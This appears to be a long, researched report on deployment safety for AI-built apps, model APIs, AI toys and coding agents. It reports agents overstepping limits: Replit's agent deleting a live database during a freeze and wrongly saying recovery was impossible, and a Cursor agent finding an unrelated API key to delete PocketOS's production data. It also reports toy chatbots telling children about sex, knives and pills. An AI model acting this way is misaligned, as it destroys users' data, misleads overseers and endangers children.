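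The paragraph cut the scanners' findings from about 20 per app to between 13 and 14, with similar results for both agents. Much of the reduction was in missing security headers and similar settings, and Deng and colleagues did not count missing headers. High-severity findings in the apps' own code are a better comparison, and they fell from 103 to 54. Asking for production-ready code had a similar effect in the replay experiment, although nobody confirmed that attackers could exploit what the scanners found.

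The extra paragraph led agents to add ready-made packages of outside code to meet the new requirements, and the average number per app roughly doubled, from about three to more than six. High-severity warnings about known flaws in such packages rose from 198 to 344. All the warnings from newly added packages involved just three packages. Twelve apps that used only safer alternatives had no high-severity warnings, so naming suitable packages in the request might prevent most of the increase. Andročec cautions that the agents chose the packages themselves and that 11 of the 12 apps came from Claude Code.

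Some of the additions were also unnecessary. Among the apps that could be compared and whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 95% already had or gained a login or session package when the request included the paragraph, compared with 45% without it. The agents treated the security rules as a list of features to build. Someone who understood the app could have left out the rules it didn't need.

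Asking a coding assistant for "production-ready" code isn't enough by itself to make the code secure. In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) included that phrase in every initial request when they asked five assistants to build a login system. They checked for protections such as locking an account after repeated failed logins, which stops an attacker from trying thousands of passwords.

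| Request | Assistants that locked the account (of 5) |
|---|---|
| Production-ready | 0 |
| Production-ready and "secure" | 1 |
| The same, with detailed official guidance | 4 |
| A second round, checking the code against that guidance | 5 |

The guidance came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Every request asked for production-ready code, so the experiment can't show whether that phrase helped, only that the code still had security gaps. The results give some support to the idea that current assistants hash passwords without being asked. Four of the five used a suitable method even with the plainest request, which is better than most of the human programmers did when nobody mentioned security.

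*Broken by Default* (2026) found a smaller effect. Instructions to follow security best practice and write production-ready code lowered the average share of flawed answers only from 64.8% to 60.8%. The five models were older, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the instructions made almost no difference on tasks that involved managing a computer's memory directly. Web apps like those in the audit seldom involve such tasks, so the result is weak evidence against the replay experiment, but it does show that brief instructions can't be relied on for every kind of software.

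### Safeguards that don't depend on the user's wording

A platform can add a request for production-ready code without knowing anything about the app, because the request is the same for a recipe collection as for a patient list. Users would then benefit even if they had never heard the phrase "production-ready". The request would usually go in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

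In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a way to automatically write system prompts that lead to safer code. They looked for ordinary coding requests that led a model to write flawed code, then generated thousands of variations of those requests. A program repeatedly rewrote the system prompt to reduce flaws, using a scanner's reports on the resulting code. The rewritten prompts cut flaws by up to 48% without making the code work less well, and the improvement carried over to requests from real developers.

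Even when asked for secure production code and told which weakness to avoid, the models wrote flawed code 23% of the time. The researchers chose test requests similar to ones that tended to cause trouble, so the rate for everyday requests is probably lower.

Developers can also train models to notice unstated rules, since missing these was the largest cause of flaws in the audit. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on tasks for which both had written working code. The model with the worse security record was less than half as likely to plan and test for unstated security needs. The researchers then trained that model on exercises in spotting these needs and writing tests for them, as well as on coding tasks. On one benchmark, the share of its answers that both worked and were secure rose by 11.5 percentage points for types of flaw it hadn't seen in training.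 Training only on examples of secure code didn't reliably have this effect.

In one version of the training, the model learned to imitate a copy of itself that had received hints about the flaw to avoid, and this made its code work less often on two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that the hints sometimes made the model focus on security at the expense of making the feature work, and they warn that security hints in a request can do the same. A user who can't read code would notice the broken feature and might well ask the agent to remove whatever was breaking it.

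A better prompt or model won't necessarily help when the agent leaves a step to the user, and even experts miss such steps. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published a version of Claude Code that contained about 512,000 lines of its own source code, because nobody had excluded a debugging file from the package. In response, *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) describes a check that runs just before publication and blocks packages containing such files, passwords or secret keys. The check made the right decision on all eight test projects, but Xie created those projects for the test, so real ones may be harder. It also runs only when a package is published, so GitHub or the agent would have to run a similar check before each upload to stop the user who uploaded a database backup.

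## Model APIs: from case-by-case approval to automatic safeguards

The audit of those 200 applications looked for flaws an attacker could exploit. An application built on an AI model can also do harm while working as its deployer intended. If the tennis club's secretary adds a chatbot to the club's site to answer questions about booking courts, a twelve-year-old member may ask it about something else.

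The secretary would use a *model API*, a service that lets other people's software send requests to an AI model and receive its answers. Deploying a model safely includes filtering harmful answers, protecting children, responding sensibly to someone in distress, and telling people what the system can't do. OpenAI first checked each application for these safeguards itself, and later left most of the work to deployers and automatic monitoring.

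### What OpenAI's reviewers asked

OpenAI opened its API on 11 June 2020 as a private beta, so developers had to ask for access to GPT-3, its language model at the time. They then had to pass a second gate before launching anything. OpenAI (2020) lists the questions its reviewers asked:

- Does OpenAI currently support this use?
- How open-ended is the application?
- How risky is it?
- How does the developer plan to deal with misuse?
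- Who are the end users?

OpenAI considered an application especially easy to misuse if it let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It preferred designs with constraints, such as human approval of outputs, limits on topics, or caps on the length of requests and answers.

OpenAI decided who could launch, but developers still had to build and maintain the protections. Reviewers judged a proposed application, and a developer could later rewrite the chatbot's instructions so that it no longer matched what they had approved. App stores have the same weakness when a developer changes a server after approval.

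There were few enough applications for people to read about each one. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* reports that by March 2021 tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3, in more than 300 apps. That averages one or two launches per working day over the nine months since the beta opened, although the reviewers presumably also saw applications that never launched.

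### The waiting list ended before the review did

On 18 November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waiting list, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately. They still needed approval to launch their applications. OpenAI (2021) says that reviewing applications before launch was part of the work that made wider access possible.

In the same announcement, OpenAI offered developers a free content filter and listed nine kinds of forbidden content, including hate, self-harm, spam and malware. It banned adult content outright because its system couldn't reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones. It said it hoped to relax such bans as its filters improved.

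The rules prohibited developers from "knowingly" generating this content or letting others do so. That wording fits a spammer better than a careless deployer, who doesn't know what a chatbot will produce after half an hour of conversation because they never tested it.

OpenAI ended the review about a year later. In March 2023, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* listed this among the changes OpenAI had made over the previous six months after hearing from developers. It said better automated monitoring had made the change possible.

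Deployment became cheaper at about the same time as it began to require less permission. The model behind ChatGPT cost $0.002 per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), a tenth of the price of OpenAI's existing GPT-3.5 models. One of its first users was Snap, which added an open-ended chatbot called My AI to Snapchat for paying subscribers. The 2020 reviewers had been most cautious about this kind of product.

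| Period | Who could launch an application | What OpenAI checked | What it left to the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Developers it had admitted, after approval | The purpose, users, risks and plan for misuse, then activity after launch | Building and running the protections |
| November 2021 | Developers in supported countries, after approval | Applications before launch, then activity | The same, including whether to use the free filter |
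| By March 2023 | Developers in supported countries | Activity after launch, with automated monitoring | Deciding whom the application suits, testing it and filtering it |
| April 2025 | The same, with proof of identity for some models | Activity, and for those models the developer's identity | The same |

OpenAI never published how many applications its reviewers turned down or sent back for changes. Without those figures, nobody can say how much harm the review prevented or how many harmless products it delayed.

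### Filters that deployers call, and filters that are already on

OpenAI replaced its early filter with a free moderation service in August 2022. The deployer's software sends text to the service, which returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm, such as violence or self-harm. The service doesn't block anything, so the deployer has to write code that calls it and handles flagged text, for example by replacing it with a polite refusal.

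Some deployers will never call the service, and others will use it to check what the user types but not what the model answers. Like Spring's password protection, it helps only those who think to use it.

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, made the opposite choice. By default, Azure filters both the user's request and the model's answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and blocks anything rated medium or high severity. Customers can make the filters stricter on their own, but need Microsoft's approval to turn them off.

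A newcomer who does nothing therefore gets a working filter from Azure, but from OpenAI gets only the model's own tendency to refuse, plus monitoring that may later lead to a suspension. Only the few deployers with unusual needs, such as a company that helps moderators sort violent posts, have to apply to Azure for an exception.

However, Azure's filters sort text by type of harm and don't account for who is reading. A general filter would probably let "Knives are usually in a kitchen drawer" through to both a cook and a five-year-old, because the sentence isn't hateful, sexual, violent or about self-harm.

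In April 2025, OpenAI added an identity check that requires some developers to show a government document before using certain advanced models. This makes it harder for someone OpenAI has banned to come back under another name, at least on those models. The check establishes who the developer is, which wasn't among the 2020 reviewers' listed questions, and leaves open their question of who will use the product.

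### The teddy bear

In November 2025, the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund published tests of AI toys in its yearly toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The group bought four toys, three of which worked well enough for a full test. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though its owner could pick a different model on a website. Kumma had no stated age range and no setting for the child's age.

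With GPT-4o, Kumma told the researchers where they might find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes advising them to ask an adult. In short conversations about mature subjects, it tended to give a little information and then change the topic. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sex in explicit detail and brought up sexual scenarios nobody had mentioned.

The researchers were adults who questioned the toys persistently, and they thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. The toys' answers also varied between attempts, so the tests show what Kumma could say but not how often a child would hear it.

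Kumma's step-by-step instructions for lighting a match came from a different model, Mistral Large, which the researchers had selected from the menu. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) mentions these instructions in its account of why OpenAI suspended FoloToy, but OpenAI had no control over what another company's model produced. By offering a choice of models, FoloToy left children dependent on the protections of whichever model was selected. A filter in FoloToy's own software would have covered every model.

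### Why long conversations go wrong

The other two toys did better. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to the AI model of that name, refused most unsuitable topics even in long conversations. Curio's privacy notice lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so the rocket probably uses OpenAI's models too. If so, the difference between the rocket and the bear came largely from what each toy maker had added.

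The third toy, a small robot called Miko 3, usually forgot each question before the next. When a researcher told it his favourite colour and asked for it straight afterwards, it couldn't recall it. This makes the robot a dull companion, but also means nobody can lead it towards a forbidden subject step by step.

OpenAI itself had said in August 2025 that its models' safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. Length would be a problem even if they didn't. If each answer has a probability p of being unsuitable, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one unsuitable answer in n is

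1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each answer has a 0.5% chance of being unsuitable (an invented figure), a child who hears 10 answers has about a 5% chance of hearing an unsuitable one. After 200 answers, the chance is about 63%. It is higher still if the chance per answer rises during a conversation. A ten-question test could therefore make a toy look safe even if it isn't safe to use for a long afternoon.

A toy maker can limit how long a conversation lasts, or how much of it the model remembers, for almost no programming cost, but it will lose some sales if children prefer a toy that remembers them. OpenAI's reviewers had considered applications safer if they limited conversation length. After the review process ended, each toy maker decided for itself whether to set any limits.

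FoloToy also doesn't fit the usual picture of an unskilled newcomer, since it had a range of AI toys and could connect them to several models. But a toy maker may know a lot about children and choking hazards without knowing how a chatbot's behavior changes over an hour of conversation. Model companies study how their models fail, but often don't know that a particular customer sells teddy bears. Making an AI toy safe takes both kinds of knowledge, and neither the platform nor the deployer necessarily has both.

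### The suspension and what followed

OpenAI suspended FoloToy in mid-November for breaking its policies, which forbid using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. FoloToy stopped selling all its AI toys and promised a company-wide safety audit. It resumed sales later that month, after what it called a full week of review and testing. It said it had strengthened its content moderation and added safety rules.

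It is unclear which model Kumma used after that. Landymore based the headline *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* on FoloToy's menu, which now offered two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI didn't confirm that it had restored access. But AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

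In March 2026, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy was still blocked, but FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. FoloToy may have advertised the wrong model, opened a new account under another name, or bought access through an intermediary. In each case, OpenAI would be unable to tell from its customer list which toys used its models.

Another toy raised the same problem. After PIRG tested a talking bunny from Alilo in December 2025, OpenAI said it had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain and was investigating (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). OpenAI monitors accounts and requests, but a request sent through a supplier's account may not show that it came from a child's toy.

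Kumma itself improved after PIRG's audit. The National (2025) reported in December that, according to PIRG, FoloToy had changed the toy. PIRG tested seven AI toys for its next report, in November 2026, and found that Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). FoloToy had changed its models, rules and filters at about the same time, so these tests can't show which change helped. The company also had an especially strong reason to fix this problem, because its bear had been in the news around the world.

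Publicity didn't have the same effect on Alilo. Its bunny gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row, despite what the company had called a rigorous review. A $120 panda from GoLabs also failed, giving the researchers a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

### What providers forbid, and what they ask at sign-up

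The main providers have rules for products like these and for apps that give advice in fields such as medicine and law. This is how their published policies stood at the end of 2025, alongside what PIRG found when it signed up as a developer a few months later.

| Provider | Apps used by minors | High-risk advice | Asked about minors at sign-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed, if the developer keeps minors safe from unsuitable content | Advice that requires a licence must involve a licensed professional | No |
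| Anthropic | Allowed with extra safeguards, such as age checks and filtering | In consumer apps, a qualified professional must review it, and users must know that AI is involved | Yes |
| Google | Not allowed for under-18s | No medical advice or clinical use | No |

For its test, PIRG applied for developer access in March 2026. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than basic contact and payment details. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to do with its models and whether they were building something for children. PIRG had signed up under a name that didn't hide its purpose, "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to da Costa in *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*.

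PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three platforms, in under 15 minutes each. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* (2026) names the platforms as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's. So Anthropic's question didn't stop PIRG from building the bear. But a provider can still use the answers to such a question to decide which accounts to watch more closely. RJ Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, said that in the companies' place she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making something for children.

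Google's ban is the strictest of the three rules, but PIRG still found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini models. Some sellers may have lied to make their toys sound better. If the claims were true, the ban failed at a question on the sign-up form, where Google could most easily have enforced it.

OpenAI doesn't let children under 13 use ChatGPT, but it lets toy makers put the same kind of model into products for three-year-olds. OpenAI defends this by saying that its policies apply to every developer and that it runs classifiers to detect harm to minors. Letting specialists build for children has some merit, because a company that makes only toys can tailor its product to five-year-olds in a way that a general chatbot can't be. PIRG's 2025 report itself cites research in which a chatbot helped primary school pupils learn English. But these benefits depend on the developer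 designing carefully for children, and OpenAI no longer checks this before launch.

The rules on advice are even harder to enforce through an API, because a clinic where a doctor reads every draft sends the same sort of request as a website where nobody does. Telling them apart requires looking at the finished service or asking the deployer for evidence.

### Retailers bring back a check before sale

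By late 2026, shops had begun to do some of the checking that model providers had given up. When NBC News tested a plush cat sold for "safe roleplay" with children as young as three, the toy described massacres and sexual violence in graphic detail. Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* that Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to take the toy off their websites after NBC contacted them.

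On 23 November, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys to under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. They had counted over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. One plush bunny for ages three and up could connect to ChatGPT.

Nine days later, the campaign group Fairplay announced that Amazon was well on the way to removing most toys with AI chatbots. Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, reports that eBay had not done the same. Amazon also plans to screen future AI toys before selling them, which Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, compares to the screening of fire extinguishers and life jackets.

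Unlike a model provider, a retailer can test the finished toy by talking to it for an hour, without knowing which model is inside or whose account pays for it. But the toy maker can change the model or its instructions the week after the toy passes. Retailers also can't screen toys they don't sell, and in 2025 FoloToy was selling Kumma from its own website.

The check also comes late. By the time Amazon removes a toy, the maker may have a warehouse full of them and families may already have one at home, whereas a developer whose application is turned down loses a proposal. The coalition asked the shops to warn those families and offer refunds.

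### How many deployers test, filter or monitor?

Toys are the best-studied products built on model APIs, but even for toys the figures are rough. Common Sense Media (2026), a group that rates media for families, found that every AI toy it tested had some kind of guardrail, but that 27% of the toys' outputs were unsuitable for children. This suggests that toy makers usually add safeguards, but that these are often inadequate. The percentage depends heavily on what the testers asked, so it doesn't measure how often the toys give unsuitable answers in ordinary play.

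Outsiders mostly can't see what safety work companies do before selling an AI toy. In Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*, Cross says that "we have practically no idea" how companies test their toys before release or which guardrails they use. Better-known products aren't much more open. For 25 of the 30 prominent AI agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic catalogue, researchers found no published results of internal safety tests. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results, and the index leaves out the small deployers whom the selection argument is about.

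There is no public figure for the share of API deployers who call a moderation service, test with the kind of people who will use the product, or read conversations after launch. No one has compared experienced deployers with newcomers on these practices, either. The toy cases can't provide this information, because PIRG chose a handful of products and didn't record who built them or how.

OpenAI could produce one of these numbers from its own records by counting the accounts that send more than, say, a thousand requests a month to its models and checking how many also call the moderation service. This would give a minimum for how many accounts filter, since some would be using a competitor's filter or their own. Comparing newer accounts with older ones would show whether newer deployers filter less. Microsoft could publish how many customers ask to turn off Azure's filters and how many it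 refuses.

### What the model, the API and the application can each know

A safeguard can be built into the model, the API around it or the deployer's application. The best place depends mostly on what information the safeguard needs.

The model's developer can train it to refuse requests that are dangerous whoever makes them, such as one for help making a nerve agent. This protects every application built on the model, and a deployer can't forget to include it. But the model's only input is the text of a conversation. Unless that text reveals the user's age, the model can't reliably distinguish a cook's question about knives from a small child's, and most of its users are adults.

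The API's operator sees many conversations, so it can notice when one account is sending thousands of suspicious requests, slow that account down, and cut it off. It can also check requests and answers with a separate filter that the conversation doesn't steer the way it can steer the model. But it usually can't see that the model is running in a plush bear, that a shop lists the toy for "ages 3+", or that a parent has complained.

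Suppose a junior member messages a tennis club's chatbot late at night about wanting to hurt herself. A well-trained model will answer kindly and suggest a helpline, and a filter can flag the message. But only the club, as the deployer, knows that it has a welfare officer, how to reach her, and whether anyone will read the flag before Monday. If nobody will, the chatbot shouldn't imply that someone is coming.

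The deployer is also responsible for telling people what the system can't do. A model can't detect that the club never connected it to the booking system, so it may confirm a court that nobody has reserved. The secretary can prevent this without programming, by adding one sentence to the page and another to the chatbot's instructions.

Deployers can pass some of what they know on to the provider. If a provider asked every new developer whether children would use the product, it could give those who said yes a stricter filter, shorter conversations and a model set up for young listeners. An honest toy maker with little knowledge of AI would then get most of the protection that Curio apparently had to build. A dishonest one could answer no, but the provider could still act on the false statement once the toy was on sale.

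## AI agents run by newcomers: deleted databases and exposed servers

A chatbot in a teddy bear can say something harmful, but an agent with access to a database can also change people's files. If a tennis club's secretary asks an agent to tidy up the membership site, one mistake could delete every member's record. If the secretary runs the agent on the club's own computer, strangers may be able to reach it from the internet.

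### Replit: one database for testing and for live data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent more than 100 hours building an app with Replit's agent. Replit's website called the platform "the safest place for vibe coding", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The agent deleted the app's live database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

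Lemkin was relying partly on the freeze, which he had repeated eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze was only text in a conversation, and Replit had no setting that could enforce it. He also hadn't realised that the version he was testing and the live app used the same database. All Replit apps worked this way at the time, according to an announcement by Replit that PulseAugur reproduces.

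Some beginners knew they needed to protect their live data but lacked a safeguard that only Replit could easily provide. In *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a thread on Replit's forum, a self-described newcomer asked how to update a live app without overwriting its data. Someone replied that Replit offered no direct way to separate the development and production databases. In another thread, *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, a contributor called this one of the most common questions from non-technical users. Another user there had tried to set up a second database, but the agent deleted the existing one, though the user recovered it.

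After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it anyway. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described the rollback feature, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent hadn't had access to the right internal documentation. Someone who knew databases well might have looked for a backup before believing the agent. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim.

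### What Replit changed

Within days, Masad announced separate test and live databases. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit planned to extend the separation to all users automatically within weeks. Replit also added a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not carry them out, though SaaStr doubted that this was a true freeze.

Replit no longer lets its agent modify the live database. The agent can read a copy, and the deployer can still edit live data by hand. This fixed limit would have prevented Lemkin's loss however the agent interpreted his instructions.

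Publishing an update can still delete data, because Replit applies any changes in the test database's structure to the live one. It flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but a beginner may approve one without understanding it. For example, if someone renames a column and doesn't confirm that it is a rename, Replit drops the column's data. The limit also covers only databases that Replit manages. If an app uses an outside database whose password is stored in the project, the agent could presumably still change that database.

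Replit also keeps a continuous history of each live database, which lets the deployer restore it to any second in the past seven days. This history is on by default, so a beginner who has never thought about backups has one.

Some older apps did not get separate databases until much later. Under Replit's previous system, copying someone's app also copied its database connection, so both apps used the same data. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

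### PocketOS: a key with too much power

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. It was not a newcomer, as some of its customers had been with it for five years. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened on 24 April 2026. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on PocketOS's *staging* system, a separate copy for testing. It ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a *volume*, the hosting company Railway's term for a storage disk.

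The agent searched for an API key that would let it do this, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single request. Nine seconds later, the live database and its backups were gone.

Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete anything in the account. Railway stored the backups on the same volume as the data, as its documentation disclosed. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

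Crane says that every Railway key has full powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replies that customers could already limit a key to one project, or to one environment within it, such as staging. But he concedes that Railway didn't make this option obvious and that the easiest path gave Crane a key with more access than the job required. A key limited to staging would have saved the live database. But none of the ordinary keys Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of action, such as managing web addresses.

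The Daily WTF also criticises PocketOS for storing such a powerful key with its code. The criticism is fair, though Crane says he would never have stored the key there if he had known what it could do.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause. The deletion request is better evidence, and it shows that the agent's instructions didn't stop it. Both Cursor's standing rules and PocketOS's own prohibited destructive steps unless someone asked for them. Like Lemkin's freeze, these rules were text for the model to read, and nothing in Railway's system enforced them.

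### Railway's fix and the gap it left

Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion sent through the API took effect immediately. As with Amazon's buckets and Supabase's tables, the safeguard covered the website before it covered commands, which agents mostly use. Within a week of the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API, as it announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026), and began delaying the deletion of the backups too. By then it had recovered PocketOS's data. Railway says it keeps separate off-site copies of customers' data in case of disasters such as hardware failure.

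Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That would have stopped the deletion, but it would also stop automated scripts that legitimately remove old volumes overnight. Delaying deletion lets those scripts run as before, but it keeps deleted data for two more days, which is a drawback mainly for someone who needs to erase it quickly.

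The delay covers deleting a volume but not *wiping* it, which empties the disk and keeps it in place. On 7 May 2026, the user muckenhammer-create accidentally replaced a volume and asked for help on Railway's support forum, in a post titled *Production Data Loss*. The user was told that a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" if it had been wiped. Customers evidently can't count on Railway's off-site disaster copies.

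Railway's customer guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, still warned in October 2026 that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway's scheduled backups are also off until the customer chooses a schedule. Replit's daily backups are off by default too, but its seven-day history is on. Railway recommends regularly saving another copy elsewhere, and its instructions involve writing a script and setting up a scheduled service. An engineer can follow them in an afternoon, but the club secretary probably wouldn't try, and might assume that a hosting company keeps backups anyway.

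Abdelwahab says that Railway used to serve mostly engineers, and that many of its users now arrive through an agent and have a much wider range of experience. He gives no figures, but his account of the composition effect comes from the platform itself. The earlier user base also helps explain the API's design, since Railway built it for people who could be expected to know what a deletion command would do.

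### Narrower powers and reversible actions

PocketOS kept its test and live systems apart, the protection that Lemkin lacked, but its key worked on both. Separation protects live data only if the agent can't get such a key.

A platform can also put a ceiling on what an agent may do. The data company Snowflake, in *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026), describes one that took full effect in September 2026. If U is the set of things a user may do and C is the ceiling, the agent may do only what is in both:

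agent's powers = U ∩ C

Suppose the secretary may read, edit and delete members' records, and the ceiling allows reading, editing and taking payments. The agent can then read and edit the records. It can't delete them, because the ceiling doesn't allow it, and it can't take payments, because the secretary can't either.

Snowflake applies the ceiling only when an agent is active, so it must be able to detect one. Railway's API couldn't distinguish the PocketOS agent from an ordinary script, because both sent the same kind of request with the same kind of key. A ceiling for agents might therefore not have helped PocketOS, while a narrower key would have worked no matter what was using it. In a company, an administrator can set the ceiling, but the secretary would depend on the platform's default.

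Limits on an agent make serious mistakes less common, and being able to undo its actions reduces the damage from those that still happen. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of deleting something important in each task (an invented figure). Over 500 tasks, the chance of at least one such deletion is about 39%. Halving the risk per task lowers that only to about 22%. If the deployer can undo deletions, the chance stays at 39%, but they will usually lose an hour rather than their business.

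This works only if someone notices in time, as Crane did within minutes. A club that opens its membership list once a month would probably miss a 48-hour window and could easily miss a seven-day one, so the right delay depends on how often people use the data.

Users also have to understand the platform's messages. In a post titled *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, the user danniel-porto, who had no backup, believed that Railway's own agent had erased everything, but the agent had only proposed the deletion. The safeguard had worked: Railway holds such changes until the user approves them, and these had been discarded.

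### How a program on one computer becomes reachable

Replit and Railway could repair their systems because they ran them, but nobody has that control over free programs that people install on their own machines, such as Ollama and OpenClaw. Ollama downloads and runs *open models*, which are AI models that anyone may download. OpenClaw, created by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, is a personal agent that can handle its owner's email and calendar and run commands. Moltbook, the social network with the unprotected database, developed around OpenClaw.

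On an ordinary computer, both programs by default wait for requests at the network address 127.0.0.1, which only that computer can reach. If the owner changes the address to 0.0.0.0, the program accepts requests from every network the computer is connected to. The secretary might do this to use the club's Ollama from a laptop at home.

Whether that change exposes the program depends on where it runs. A home router normally blocks outside connections unless the owner allows them. A rented cloud server often has a public address and no router in front of it, so the same change can open the program to the whole internet. The remaining protections are a firewall, if the owner has set one up, and a login, if the program requires one.

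### What the scans counted

The security companies SentinelOne and Censys searched for reachable Ollama installations over 293 days. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 in 130 countries. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* gives two much lower counts by other researchers. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gives the best-documented figure for OpenClaw. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* and fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* repeat totals from a public tracker whose method is unclear.

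| Program | Who counted | When | Reachable installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Cisco Talos | September 2025 | 1,139 |
| Ollama | SentinelOne and Censys | Total over 293 days | 175,108 |
| Ollama | An independent researcher | April 2026 | About 25,000 |
| OpenClaw | Censys | 31 January 2026 | 21,639 |
| OpenClaw | Public tracker | April 2026 | 250,586 |
| OpenClaw | Public tracker | About June 2026 | 605,904 |

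AI Productivity describes the rise from 1,139 to 25,000 as a 22-fold increase in seven months, but the two counts come from different researchers, and the difference may mostly reflect their methods. The figure of 175,108 includes every installation seen during the 293 days, however briefly it was online. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reports that about 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the activity. That is close to the independent researcher's 25,000, so a reasonable guess is that the number of hosts open at any given moment is in the low tens of thousands.

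The OpenClaw counts rose partly because the program quickly became popular. Censys saw reachable installations grow from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. Researchers can't tell from these counts whether users were becoming more careless, because that would require the share of all installations that were exposed, and nobody knows how many people run OpenClaw privately.

"Reachable" also means different things for the two programs. The 25,000 Ollama servers required no password, so strangers could run models on them at the owners' expense. Most of the OpenClaw installations that Censys found displayed a page but required a secret token to use the agent. AI Insight Log therefore overstates the risk when it claims that any exposed installation gives an attacker full control of the machine, though this may be true where the login is missing or faulty.

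Briefly's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* reports that more than 48% of the Ollama installations advertised tool calling, and describes them as able to run code and contact other systems. That probably overstates the danger, because a model with tool calling only writes requests to use tools, and other software has to carry them out. The scans read each server's description of its features, so they don't show how many servers had such software attached. Where it is attached, a stranger might be able to do much more than generate text.

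### Were the defaults safe?

Ollama's default address setting was safe, but it was the software's only barrier, and users changed it. The 25,000 servers were running without a password, so changing the address was evidently enough to open them if no router or firewall blocked access.

On an ordinary computer, OpenClaw's default was also to accept only local connections. That setting doesn't work well in a *container*, a package that runs a program in its own isolated space, because "this computer only" then means the container itself, and the owner can't reach the agent from outside it. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure* documentation as of October 2026, the program therefore accepts connections from any network by default when it detects a container. The standard package doesn't open a path from the internet to the container. If an owner opens one, the agent may be exposed even when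 the owner has set a common Linux firewall to block outsiders, because Docker, a popular tool for running containers, can route traffic around the firewall's rules.

As of October 2026, OpenClaw has a second barrier for such cases. It creates a secret token during setup, even for local use, and won't start on an open address if no login is configured. It also rejects blank passwords and the sample passwords in its instructions. The project has disabled an old switch that turned off one of its identity checks, and a security audit command warns about other risky settings. The login requirement gives people who need remote access more protection than MongoDB's safer default did, because MongoDB still didn't require a password.

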